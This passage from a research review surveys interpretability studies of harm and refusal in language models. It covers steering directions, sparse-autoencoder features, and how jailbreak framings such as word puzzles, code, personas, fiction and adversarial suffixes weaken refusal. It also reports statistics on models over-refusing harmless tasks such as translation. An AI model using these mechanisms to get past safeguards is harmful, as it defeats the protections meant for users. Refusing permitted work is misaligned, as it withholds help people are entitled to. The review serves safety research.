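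The researchers compared the activations at two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt. In ordinary examples, the models refused the harmful requests and accepted the harmless ones, so the effects of harmfulness and refusal could not be separated. The researchers therefore used the models' mistakes, which were harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. They checked whether the activations for each mistake were closer to those for refused harmful requests or to those for accepted harmless ones.

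Zhao and colleagues compared the model's representations at two positions in the prompt. At the last token of the request, accepted harmful requests lay near other harmful requests, and refused harmless requests lay near other harmless ones. At the last token of the prompt, both kinds grouped instead by whether the model went on to refuse. Even if the accepted harmful requests were milder than the refused ones, that would not explain why they changed groups between two positions in the same prompt.

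Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. The harmfulness direction also varies more across categories of harm than the refusal direction does.

Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates cannot show that the two do different things. To tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues devised a test in which the two should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. This reversed the usual link between harm and words of refusal. The table shows the typical answers.

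| Request | Without steering | Steered with the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

Steering with the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement of the request, while steering with the refusal direction pushed it towards "No" whatever the request was. The most informative result is in the bottom right cell, where adding the refusal direction made the model answer that a harmful request was not harmful. A direction that represented harm should have left the answer at "Certainly".

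A reader of Zhao and colleagues' summary objected that answering "No" to a question differs from declining to answer it. The researchers agreed, and replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words that express refusal. They left open whether models have any broader concept of declining.

If the shallow reading is right, a weak refusal signal at the start of an answer may mean either that the model will comply or only that its answer will not open with the usual words of refusal. A task that requires the answer to start with a letter or a line of dialogue could therefore weaken the signal without making the model any more likely to comply.

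Chua and colleagues found that the harm and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B diverge most in the late layers. An activation there can lie far along the harm direction and hardly at all along the refusal direction, so the model could represent harm without refusing.

### The link varies between models

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, separated harm from refusal by a different route, in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They first identified the attention heads that contribute most to refusal, then ran harmful and harmless prompts with those heads switched on and off. With the heads off, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts should reflect harm without refusal. To isolate refusal, they compared two differences:

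refusal ≈ (harmful, heads on − harmful, heads off) − (harmless, heads on − harmless, heads off)

The second bracket cancels any effect of switching off the heads that is common to all prompts. In practice, the researchers trained linear probes on these differences and used the probes' weights as the directions.

Wu and colleagues added the harmfulness direction while the models answered 100 ambiguous prompts, each with an innocent and a sinister reading. Qwen then took the sinister reading in 96% of cases, Mistral in 74% and Llama in 42%. Qwen and Mistral refused in more than 93% of those cases, but Llama refused in only 9.5% and usually wrote something dark with a warning attached. Half of the prompts asked for stories or descriptions, and Wu and colleagues suggest that Llama complied because the prompts broke no rule. In Llama, at least, representing a text as harmful does not automatically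 lead to a refusal.

The attention heads seem to be an essential part of the link between recognised harm and refusal. The researchers switched them off and amplified the harmfulness direction up to twentyfold. The answers became more toxic, but the refusal rate stayed at zero, so the stronger signal did not trigger refusal by another route.

The refusal direction also had very different effects in the three models. Before steering, none of them refused any of the harmless prompts from two general collections, Alpaca and Guanaco. After Wu and colleagues added the direction, the refusal rates were as follows.

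| Model | Alpaca | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 42% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18% | 28% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the models represent refusal. In Llama, the direction corresponds to recognisable words such as "legal", while in Qwen it corresponds mostly to fragments of code. They take this as a sign that Qwen spreads refusal over many dimensions. Their method may also explain part of the contrast, because they set the steering strength with a formula that targets a given probe reading, and the same reading may not mean equally strong steering in every model. Joad and colleagues got an older Qwen model to refuse at least 90% of their harmless prompts with ten of their 11 directions, although it had already refused half of those prompts without steering.

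The same drop along a measured refusal direction may end refusal in one model and barely affect it in another. Researchers studying framings therefore have to establish how large a drop substantially reduces refusal in each model.

### From particular harms to a general refusal

The separate directions for harmfulness and refusal show that the two are distinct, but not how one leads to the other. Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed picture because they can split an activation into many narrower features.

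In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for the features behind refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they kept the features most closely aligned with the refusal direction. They then estimated how much each feature affected the choice between "I", which opens a typical refusal, and the first word of a compliant answer.

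They repeated this for seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama mattered in every category. The researchers treated these as refusal features, and treated those that mattered only in some categories as representations of particular harms, such as violence or drugs. Suppressing the shared features ended refusal more effectively than suppressing the specific ones, even within the specific ones' own category.

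To test whether the harm features drive the refusal features, Yeo and colleagues set the harm features to negative values and measured the activity of the refusal features at the template tokens after the request. That activity fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Doing the same to a random set of 100 times as many features reduced it by only 5% and 19%. The probability of "I" as the first word also fell far more than it did with the random set.

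This is good evidence that the model's representation of particular harms contributes to its refusal, but it is probably incomplete. Yeo and colleagues considered only features close to the refusal direction, so they would have missed harm features that point elsewhere, and about half of the refusal activity remained. They also labelled features by whether the categories share them, so a feature for harm in general would count as a refusal feature.

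Anthropic's researchers traced a similar sequence in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method that maps how features raise or lower one another's activation leading to a particular output token. They asked the model how to make a bomb and worked back from the "I" that began its refusal. The word "bomb" activated features for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", these activated features for making a bomb, and then features for requests about dangerous weapons. These and features for human-assistant conversations activated a group of features for harmful requests and refusals, which made the model more likely to output "I".

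A model sometimes has to infer that a request is dangerous before it can refuse. Haiku will advertise bleach or ammonia as a cleaning product, but it refuses to advertise cleaning with both because mixing them produces a toxic gas, even though no single word in the request is alarming.

Across prompts, the researchers found two broad kinds of feature. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, responded mainly to text like that used in pretraining, when a model first learns to predict ordinary documents. These features fed into more general ones that responded to many kinds of harmful request, mostly within conversations. Sparse dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that a model learns about many kinds of harm in pretraining, and that finetuning then connects this knowledge to a general representation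 of harmful requests, which triggers refusal.

Work on smaller models fits this account. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that a linear direction could separate harmful from harmless requests in 12 open models, including base models, which have not been trained as assistants, and models whose refusal had been removed. A model can evidently carry information about harm without refusing, although differences in wording between the two sets of requests can help any such classifier tell them apart.

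The role of conversation features in Haiku suggests one way a framing could bypass refusal. If the general features respond mainly to requests from a user to an assistant, a framing that makes the prompt look less like one, such as a script or a document to complete, might activate the features for particular harms but not the general ones. The Haiku study did not test this conjecture.

Haiku also contains a clear example of one representation suppressing a different kind of refusal, one due to missing knowledge. By default in conversations, the model activates features for being unable to answer. When a question is about someone well known, such as Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress this default and the model answers. When the name is unfamiliar, the default stays on and the model responds that it does not know. The hypothesis about framings requires a task representation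 to have a comparable effect on refusals of harmful requests. The Haiku example shows that a model can learn this kind of inhibition, but only for familiar names and refusals due to missing knowledge.

The maps show what follows from where each attention head attends, but not why it attends there. They also don't show why Haiku was slow to refuse one disguised request. The published examples are cases where the method worked well.

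### How steering produces a refusal

Most causal evidence about refusal comes from adding a vector to the residual stream or removing one. Interpreting this evidence requires knowing how the rest of the model responds to the change. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) examined that response in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B.

An attention head does two separable things. It decides how much each token position should draw on every earlier one, and it determines what information to copy from there. With normalisation left out, the head's output at position i is

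output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) h(j) W

where A(i, j) is the attention that position i pays to position j, h(j) is the residual stream at j, and the matrix W determines what the head copies. Researchers call the computation of A the QK circuit, after "queries" and "keys", and the copying step the OV circuit, after "output" and "values".

Cheng and colleagues froze each part in turn in the state it would have had without steering. Adding the refusal vector made Llama 3.2 3B refuse 97 of 100 harmless prompts. It still refused 86 when they froze the attention scores, but only one when they froze the copied values. Averaged over the three models, and over tests that added and subtracted the vector, freezing the scores reduced the steering effect by 8.83% and freezing the values reduced it by 64%. Shielding the MLPs from the vector's direct influence reduced it by about 45%.

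The vector therefore works mainly by changing what attention heads copy. The researchers could interpret these changes by reading them as scores over the vocabulary. For example, one head in Gemma turned the steering vector into higher scores for words meaning "forbidden", and did so for vectors obtained in three different ways.

Those vectors were not much alike, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, but they acted through nearly the same parts of the model. About 10% of the connections between components reproduced 85% of the steering effect, and the sets of connections for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more. The connections found for one vector also worked for the others. This may help explain why Joad and colleagues' 11 directions had such similar effects, though Cheng and colleagues studied only refusals related to harm.

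It would be a mistake to conclude that attention scores are unimportant for refusal in general. Cheng and colleagues added the vector at every token position. If αs is the added vector and the attention scores stay fixed, the output becomes

Σⱼ A(i, j) (h(j) + αs) W = Σⱼ A(i, j) h(j) W + αsW

because the attention paid from any position sums to 1. The extra term, αsW, is the same wherever the head looks. In an ordinary prompt, the harm signal starts at the request, and some head has to attend to the request to bring the signal forward. A framing that drew attention away from the request could weaken refusal, and an experiment that puts the vector everywhere would not detect this.

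### Where a framing could interfere

On this evidence, refusal depends on three stages. The model has to recognise the harm as it processes the request, carry that information to the start of the answer, and use it to generate a refusal. A framing could disrupt any of these stages.

If a framing disturbs recognition, the harm features and the harmfulness direction should be weak at the request itself, so it matters where they are measured. Zhao and colleagues measured at the last token of the user's instruction, which in a plain request is also the last token of the harmful content. When a framing follows the harmful content, the two positions differ, and a weak reading at the end of the instruction could reflect the framing even if the signal at the harmful words is unchanged.

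If a framing disturbs the transfer from recognised harm to refusal, the harm features should stay active while the refusal features weaken. Yeo and colleagues looked for this pattern by comparing harmful requests that got past refusal after being paraphrased to seem innocent with explicit versions that the model refused. In Llama, the refusal features were 40% weaker in the paraphrases and the harm features only 10% weaker, which suggests that the paraphrasing disturbed the transfer. In Gemma, the refusal features were 73% weaker, but the harm features were also 49% weaker, so recognition may have suffered too. However, the researchers traced much of the change in the harm features to the template tokens, where a failure of transfer would also show up.

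The design of a second experiment by Yeo and colleagues rules out one of these possibilities. They left the harmful request unchanged and added a suffix that reframed it, for instance as fiction. The suffix reduced the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. Because the suffix came after the request, it could not have changed the model's state at the request, so the reduction must have arisen at the suffix or later. However, the suffixes came from an adversarial collection, and in one Gemma example a single word caused a large drop. The effect may therefore depend on particular words as well as the overall framing.

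If the framing disturbs expression, the refusal signal forms at the start of the answer but does not determine the first words. Competition from the task's own answer or late blocking could cause this. Models are likely to differ most at this stage, since the same kind of refusal vector worked unevenly across Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Steering experiments also provide evidence mainly about this stage, because they supply the refusal signal directly and skip the steps that normally produce it.

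## Framings in which the model does not register the harm

The simplest alternative to the bypass hypothesis is that the framing keeps the model from registering the harm. If so, signs that the model recognizes harm should be weak at the request, and adding that recognition should make it refuse. The best evidence on both predictions comes from a case involving a single prompt.

### A word the model had not put together

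Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a direct request for bomb-making instructions, and how a disguised version of the request partly succeeds. The disguised prompt contained a word puzzle with "bomb" as the answer and a request for instructions on making one, without naming the weapon. Haiku wrote the word, gave a sentence of general information, and then refused to continue.

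Haiku began with the right word, but the trace suggests that it had not recognised the subject beforehand. Separate groups of features each computed one part of the word and raised the scores of matching output tokens. The model never combined the parts internally, so it had no representation of the weapon until it had written the word.

Even then, Haiku did not refuse at once. At that token, the two most relevant features for harmful requests or refusals reached only about 30% and 10% of their peak on the direct request. The researchers suspected that Haiku now represented the topic of bombs but not the user's wish to make one, because attention had failed to connect the word in the answer with the instruction in the prompt. To test this, they activated a feature for making bombs at that word. Features for harmful requests then became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating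 features for bombs in general raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most. However, the researchers had set the bomb-making feature to ten times the level it reached later in the answer, so its normal level might not have been enough to trigger refusal.

The features for making a bomb became active a few words later, when Haiku restated the request in its answer. Haiku had not registered the harm before that point, and once it did, the tendency to refuse competed with the tendency to finish the sentence. Haiku usually finished the sentence and refused at the start of the next one.

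In April 2025, Anthropic described a variant that failed, in which the prompt spelled out the word "bomb" letter by letter and Haiku refused. The researchers had expected this version to fall between the direct request and the successful disguise, but Haiku seemed to refuse it more readily than the direct request. Features for making bombs did not visibly contribute to the refusal. Haiku also refused a harmless question about detecting a bomb when the word was spelled out, though it answered the same question under the successful disguise. Its mistaken refusal implied that the user wanted to build a bomb, so a refusal does not prove that the model has understood the request.

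The researchers speculate that spelled-out words resemble attempts to evade refusal in Haiku's training, but they found no feature to confirm this. When they traced the refusal backwards, they mostly reached error nodes, which represent computation that the method's features do not capture. The maps also include only active features, so they cannot show why a refusal feature stayed inactive. They do not explain attention either, which Haiku's delayed refusal seemed to depend on.

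### How much a framing lowers the harm reading

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, examined whether losing the harm signal could explain why many kinds of jailbreak work. They applied 25 jailbreaks to 352 harmful requests, using methods that ranged from personas and poems to nonsense strings found by an algorithm. The version published in 2026 added one method and three Llama models. Their harmfulness direction is the mean difference in activations between harmful questions and harmless rewrites of them. The rewrites keep most of the same words, so the direction is less likely to reflect vocabulary alone.

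They measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the activations at each token. In Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, the similarity for a bare harmful request rose steeply towards the end of the instruction and tended to fall over the answer. Every successful method they plotted had a lower similarity at the end of the instruction than the bare request did. Requests for poems and prompts that surround the request with distractions reduced it the most.

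The size of the drop in the harm reading did not predict success. Poems got past refusal in only 33% of attempts on Vicuna 13B. An evil persona lowered the reading less in Qwen1.5 14B, yet it succeeded 96% of the time. The readings fell much less in MPT 7B than in the other models, although several methods worked well on it.

It is also uncertain whether the direction measures harm. Ball and colleagues read it at the marker that ends the instruction, close to where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model refuses. Ball and colleagues validated the direction by adding it to harmless questions and checking that the models refused, but a refusal direction would pass the same check. When they averaged over all prompt tokens instead, the reductions were smaller in every model except MPT 7B. The reported reductions may therefore partly reflect a weaker refusal signal.

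They also ran a causal test. They averaged the change each method made to the activations, then subtracted this average from the activations while the model processed requests that had bypassed refusal through other methods. They repeated the test after removing the harmfulness direction from the average. The table shows how many requests still succeeded.

| Model | Full average subtracted | Average without the harmfulness direction | Random vector |
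|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

In the first three models, the harmfulness direction accounts for much of the effect, but what remains still restores refusal more often than a random vector does. In MPT 7B, the direction accounts for hardly any of the effect. Even in the first three, the test cannot show that losing the harm signal caused the compliance, because subtracting the full average partly adds the harmfulness direction, which can produce a refusal regardless of why the model complied.

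Removing that direction also left the averages for different methods almost as similar as before, so the methods share some other effect. Ball and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise harm without triggering refusal, or that its tendency to follow instructions may outweigh its tendency to refuse.

### Three combinations of harm and refusal

Chua and colleagues measured harm and refusal separately, which Ball and colleagues had not done. The table gives their results for three types of framing at a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

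| Framing | Harm signal at the end of the request | Refusal signal before the answer | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | High | Low | Both high |
| Innocent-sounding rewrite | Lower than for harmless requests | High | Both high |
| Computer code | Near zero | Near zero | Weaker than for the other two |

Code is the clearest example of a framing in which the model does not register the harm. For code prompts, the harm signal stayed near zero in every layer. Code prompts also overlapped with harmless prompts in Qwen 2.5 7B.

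The rewrites are harder to explain. A missing harm signal should leave refusal inactive, but the refusal signal was active and the model still complied. Either something kept that signal from determining the answer, or the refusal direction captures something other than whether the model will refuse. The harm reading was already strongly negative in the first few layers, before the model could have processed much of the meaning, which suggests that wording is partly responsible. Chua and colleagues note that such rewrites resemble educational or safety-minded text. In Qwen, they report moderate to high readings on both directions for rewrites and personas, so the three patterns do not fully hold in that model.

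To track the signals during the answer, the researchers computed new directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's responses. The new harm direction contrasts harmful answers with harmless ones, so it should respond to any harmful text. The return of the harm signal during the answer is therefore not surprising in itself, but the lack of refusal after it needs explaining.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examines a related failure, in which an attacker supplies the opening words of the answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a monitor that read the model's harm representation flagged every harmful prompt under attack, with no false alarms, so a readable harm signal does not guarantee refusal once an answer has begun. Strengthening that signal by adding the harm direction to the model restored refusal for 71–83% of harmful prompts at the best settings, but also made the model refuse 40–50%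 of harmless ones.

Chua and colleagues then trained models so that the harm and refusal signals would rise together. If code hides the harm from the model, this training should help less against code, because there is little harm signal to strengthen. In Llama, the training cut the success rate of rewrites from 47% to 6%, but that of code only from 35% to 29%. Ordinary refusal training on the same data produced a similar contrast, with 5% for rewrites and 46% for code, so the result does not confirm that code hides the harm. Code may instead be too unlike the training examples for either kind of training to carry over.

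*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) provides evidence that jailbreaks do not generally stop a model from registering harm. The researchers paired requests that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B had refused with altered versions that the models answered. In the answered versions, the refusal direction stayed substantially active in the middle layers. Some early attention heads that normally contribute to it became much less active, which the researchers traced to the wording added around the request, but other heads in the middle layers stayed active. Suppressing eight of the early heads raised compliance with requests that lacked the added wording from 0% to over 95%.

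The surviving signal does not show whether the models had registered the harm. Yin, Han and Li took their direction from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. In the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harm and refusal directions were most closely aligned at about that depth, so the signal could reflect either. The heads that stayed active also responded especially strongly to the added wording, so they may partly detect prompts that look like attacks, as Haiku may have done with the spelled-out word.

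### Features that are absent and features that are held down

A safety feature can be inactive either because nothing in the prompt activates it or because other active features suppress it. A probe that reads activations cannot distinguish these cases, since the feature reads zero in both. The difference matters for the bypass hypothesis because a task representation could be suppressing the feature.

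Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, developed a score to separate the two cases. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what an MLP does to its input. Each feature has an input direction e and becomes active when the residual stream extends far enough along it. Some active features write vectors that point against another feature's input direction and so hold it down. For a feature f, the researchers calculate three quantities:

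drive = e · r̄

suppression = Σ |w(s, f)| ā(s), over the active features s that push f down

criticality = share of refused prompts that the model answers when f is set to zero

Here r̄ is the residual stream averaged over the prompt, w(s, f) is the strength of the connection from s to f, and ā(s) is the average activity of s. The score is the product of the three measures, with the first two standardised across features. It should be high for a feature that the prompt drives, that other features suppress, and that refusal depends on. Drive and suppression are not fully separated, because the residual stream already contains the suppressing features' output. The measured drive therefore differs from what f would have received without them.

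Swain and Dutta tested whether framings suppress such features. They had another model reframe refused requests, for example as fiction, technical documentation or teaching material, until the target model complied. They report ten features in each of three instruction-tuned models. Of these 30 features, 20 became less active, and suppression had risen for 19 of the 20. In the most extreme case, in Qwen3-1.7B, suppression quadrupled and activity fell by 80%. The other ten features became more active. Setting one of these, in Gemma 3 4B, to zero undid up to 82.5% of refusals, the largest effect of any feature tested in that model. A framing can evidently succeed while leaving some of the most important refusal features active.

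The researchers then left the prompts unchanged and amplified the suppressing features. Raising these to eight times their normal activity reduced the target features' activity by 42% on average, and the models answered 29% of the prompts they had refused. Amplifying random features from the same layers led to answers in 5% of cases. In the reverse test, weakening the suppressing features in a framed prompt, or restoring the feature they held down, rarely brought refusal back. Swain and Dutta take this to mean that refusal depends on many features together. This result also leaves open whether the suppression made the framed requests succeed.

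These results may have little to do with recognising harm. In Qwen3-8B, all 50 candidate features were in the last seven of 36 layers, and about half were in the final layer. Features that late probably help turn a decision into words, so suppressing them would fit late blocking better than a failure to register the harm. The suppression measure also sums the influence of all active features that push f down, so it does not show whether features representing the fiction or the lesson are responsible.

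### Separating the request from its framing

A more direct approach is to separate what a prompt asks for from how it frames the request. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, trained a small network to do this from a language model's activations. They had GPT-4.1 write prompts that put the same goal in different framings and different goals in the same framing. This gave them 6,269 prompts, including versions that state the goal without any framing.

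The network turns each activation into two vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training pulls together the goal vectors of prompts with the same goal and the framing vectors of prompts with the same framing. It also penalises overlap between the two vectors and requires that the original activation can be rebuilt from both together.

The goal and framing vectors were only partly separate. In Llama 3 8B, a prompt's goal accounted for 37% of the variation in the goal vectors, and its framing accounted for 18%. In the framing vectors, the goal accounted for 18% and the framing for 22%, so these vectors reflected the goal almost as much as the framing. Farzam and colleagues intended some overlap, since not every goal fits naturally into every framing. In Llama 2 7B, information about the goal and information about the framing peaked at different layers, which the researchers interpret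 as a sign of distinct pathways.

A model's activations still carry information about the goal of a request when the framing changes. For fluent framings such as a film script, this counts against the idea that the framing erases the request. But a model can represent a goal without registering it as harmful, and it may not use the information that a probe network reads from its activations.

Farzam and colleagues also propose a formula for why a framing might work. The model complies if

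ω(F) · (r − b) > U

where r and b list the rewards and penalties of carrying out the task, ω(F) is the weight that framing F gives to each consideration, and U is a threshold. On this account, the framing leaves the harm in place but makes it count for less, which is closer to competition than to unregistered harm. The formula motivates their method, but their experiments do not measure the weights.

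### Which framings hide the harm

The model's failure to register harm best explains framings that keep the harmful content out of the prompt's plain words, such as word puzzles and code. The evidence for the puzzle is causal but comes from only one prompt in one model, while the evidence for code comes from average readings for one method in two models. A task representation could still contribute in both cases if working on letters or code keeps the model from assembling the harmful meaning. To test this, researchers would have to remove the task representation and check whether the harm signal appears before the answer begins.

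Innocent-sounding rewrites fit less well, because the harm signal disappeared in Llama but apparently not in Qwen, and the refusal signal stayed active. They also change the request's wording, so the model may be responding to a milder request as well as a new framing.

The evidence on fiction is mixed. Poems produced some of the largest drops in Ball and colleagues' measure of harm, but that measure may partly reflect refusal. Yeo and colleagues also found that refusal features weakened when a reframing came after the request, which cannot be explained by the model failing to register harm when it processed the request.

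Personas need another explanation, since they left the harm signal intact in Llama, and Chowdhury and colleagues report the same for roleplay.

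## How refusal varies with the task wrapped around the same text

Most framings change several things at once. Researchers can isolate the effect of the task by keeping the text fixed and changing only what the model has to do with it. Maskey and colleagues come closest to this design, but their aim was to explain why models refuse harmless tasks, so their results are only indirect evidence about why models carry out harmful ones.

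### Twelve tasks

Maskey and colleagues started with five tasks, which were judging the sentiment of a text, translating it, rephrasing it, decrypting a cipher, and answering a question from a supplied document. Most of the texts were ordinary instructions, harmless sentences that sound dangerous, or openly harmful requests. The cipher and document tasks had their own texts. The researchers later added seven tasks, for a total of 3,725 prompts. GPT-4o classified whether Llama 3.1 8B had refused, and a second model's classifications matched 95.2% of those it checked.

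The table gives the results for every task except rephrasing, which the researchers did not treat as benign. The last column counts the refusals they considered correct because the prompt was harmful.

| Task | Benign prompts | Mistaken refusals | Rate | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 49 | 18 | 36.7% | 10 |
| Judging sentiment | 47 | 13 | 27.7% | 7 |
| Finding keywords | 645 | 155 | 24.0% | 61 |
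| Replying in a conversation | 186 | 17 | 9.1% | 63 |
| Drafting a message | 186 | 12 | 6.5% | 59 |
| Continuing a passage | 186 | 11 | 5.9% | 56 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 186 | 3 | 1.6% | 0 |
| Shuffling characters | 186 | 3 | 1.6% | 5 |
| Shuffling words | 186 | 1 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Decrypting a cipher | 60 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Answering from a document | 30 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The range from 0.5% to 36.7% probably overstates the effect of the task, because the texts also differed. Six of the tasks have exactly 186 benign prompts each, which suggests they share a set of texts. The highest rate among these six is 9.1%. The zeros for ciphers and documents are weak evidence about the effect of framing, since those tasks used other material.

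The six tasks with 186 prompts each still show a clear contrast. Llama mistakenly refused 7 of 558 prompts (1.3%) that asked it to label or shuffle a text, and 40 of 558 (7.2%) that asked it to reply to a text, continue it or turn it into a message. Correct refusals differed much more, with 6 in the first group and 178 in the second. The figures for correct refusals are counts rather than rates, but if the six tasks also shared their harmful texts, the task greatly affected whether Llama refused them.

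Some of the numbers depend on how the researchers sorted the refusals. For example, they list translation as benign, so every refusal to translate should count as a mistake, yet they count 10 refusals of translation prompts as correct.

### When a low refusal rate is a failure

Llama never refused to label the parts of speech in a harmful text, but that isn't a bypass, because the labels don't help the user do anything dangerous. Potential harm doesn't explain all the differences between tasks, though. A one-word sentiment judgement is just as harmless, but Llama refused more than a quarter of the prompts that asked for one. This may be because judging sentiment requires the model to consider what the text means, while shuffling its words does not. The sentiment prompts may also have contained more alarming texts, because many of the texts came from XSTest, a set of safe prompts designed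 to sound unsafe.

Translation is the disputed case, and Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) score it the opposite way in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. They combined 1,357 harmful texts with nine ordinary tasks and counted a harmful output as a failure. They point out that a professional code requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public. Averaged over nine models, the rate of harmful output was 51.2% for translation, 40.0% for summarising, 26.8% for extending the text, and 7.1% for writing new posts on its topic.

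These figures do not measure refusal. A faithful translation of a harmful text is almost certain to be harmful, while a model can write about the same topic without repeating the harm. Chu and colleagues also rated how much each harmful output drew on the supplied text, from 1 to 5. Translations, summaries and polished versions averaged above 4.9, so the models were mostly repeating what the user had given them. That can still cause harm, for instance by making instructions available to people who could not read the original.

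The choice of scoring can reverse how a model is judged. Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of the model that Maskey and colleagues studied, had the lowest rate of harmful outputs in Chu and colleagues' comparison, at 4.3%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the newest models, had rates of 35.5% and 38.9%. Some of the caution that made Llama look safe here would count as error under the other scoring.

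Chu and colleagues also found that telling models to check a text for safety before translating it substantially reduced harmful outputs. The models could evidently recognise the harm when told to look for it. Without that instruction, they may have recognised the harm and translated the text anyway, or they may not have recognised it. Telling which happened requires measurements inside the model.

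### Activations that group by task

Maskey and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the final token, where the model begins its answer, and asked whether activations group by task or by refusal. They used the silhouette score, which compares two distances for each activation. If a is the average distance to the other members of its own group, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group, then

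silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all activations lies between −1 and 1, and higher values mean tighter and better separated groups. When the researchers grouped the prompts by task, the score peaked at 0.45 at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, which means that an activation was typically a little over half as far from its own group as from the nearest other group. When they grouped the prompts within each task by whether the model refused, the score peaked in a later layer at only 0.17, which means that an activation was typically more than four-fifths as far from its own group as from the other.

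The prompts that the model mistakenly refused were inside the clusters for their tasks, near prompts that it had answered. At layer 12, the centres of the refused and answered prompts within a task were about half as far apart as the centres of different tasks. Maskey and colleagues conclude that the model first arranges its activations by task, and that a mistaken refusal is a small displacement within that arrangement. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B showed a similar pattern, with peak scores by task of 0.55 and 0.45.

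Some of this clustering follows from the experiment's design. Each task had its own standard instruction, and a probe could identify the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer and 99% by layer 6. Refused and answered prompts for the same task share that instruction and differ only in the text, so they would be close together even if the task had no influence on refusal. Testing several wordings of each instruction could have shown whether the prompts clustered by task or by wording.

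The order of events is also less clear for harmful requests. The refusal direction best separated refused harmful prompts from answered benign ones at layers 11 and 17, with hardly any overlap at layer 11, one layer before the task clusters were sharpest. The account in which the task comes first and refusal second therefore fits mistaken refusals better than correct ones.

A cluster is also weaker evidence of a task representation than a function vector, which makes a model perform a task when researchers add it to the model's activations. Maskey and colleagues did not move activations from one cluster to another to see whether this changed the model's task or its decision to refuse. Because they measured activations only at the final token, their results cannot show whether a task weakens the model's recognition of harm in the text or its later use of that recognition. Both are possible,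 since the instruction usually came before the text.

### How much of refusal the tasks share

If each task had its own way of producing refusal, the refusal directions computed for different tasks should differ. Maskey and colleagues computed two kinds:

direction for harmful requests = mean(harmful, refused) − mean(benign, answered)

over-refusal direction = mean(benign, refused) − mean(benign, answered)

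They then measured how much of each set of directions the single best-fitting direction could capture.

| Model | Harmful requests | Over-refusal | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% | 4.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 |

In all three models, the refusal of harmful requests looks much the same whatever the task (first column). This is evidence against a strong version of the bypass hypothesis, in which each task sets up a separate refusal mechanism or none at all. A task could still prevent this shared mechanism from activating, but it would have to act at an earlier step.

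However, the part the tasks share may be the model's recognition of harm rather than refusal, because the direction for harmful requests, like others computed this way, may mix the two. Comparing refused and answered harmful prompts within the same task would help separate them. Over-refusal directions largely avoid this problem because both sets of prompts used to compute them are benign, which may be one reason they vary more.

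The evidence that mistaken refusals depend on the task is weaker outside Llama, as Maskey and colleagues acknowledge. The gap between the two columns is small in Qwen and Gemma, and the two kinds of direction have a cosine similarity of 0.90 in Gemma, compared with 0.67 in Llama. An earlier Llama measurement on the original five tasks gave 0.41 at layer 17, so the result depends on the prompts. All 48 mistaken refusals in those five tasks came from translation and sentiment, so they are limited evidence of how over-refusal varies between tasks.

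*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) gives some independent support for the idea that some refusals take more directions to capture than others. It distinguishes between refusals that come from safety training and refusals in more general contexts. For the general kind, even five directions together failed to capture the behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B.

### Changing the refusals

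Steering tests more directly whether the differences between tasks matter. Maskey and colleagues compared removing the harmful-refusal direction from every prompt with steering each prompt according to its task. The table shows the share of prompts that Llama refused.

| Intervention | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 65% |
| Removing one direction for all tasks | 25% | 20% |
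| Steering by task | 0% | 30% |

Steering by task eliminated the mistaken refusals and preserved more of the correct ones. Correct refusals still fell by more than half, so even this method did not cleanly separate the two kinds. The result suggests that an activation's position within its task cluster contains information useful for controlling refusal. It does not show that the task representation causes or prevents refusal, because the intervention changed the refusal signal and left the task in place. The figures come from single runs.

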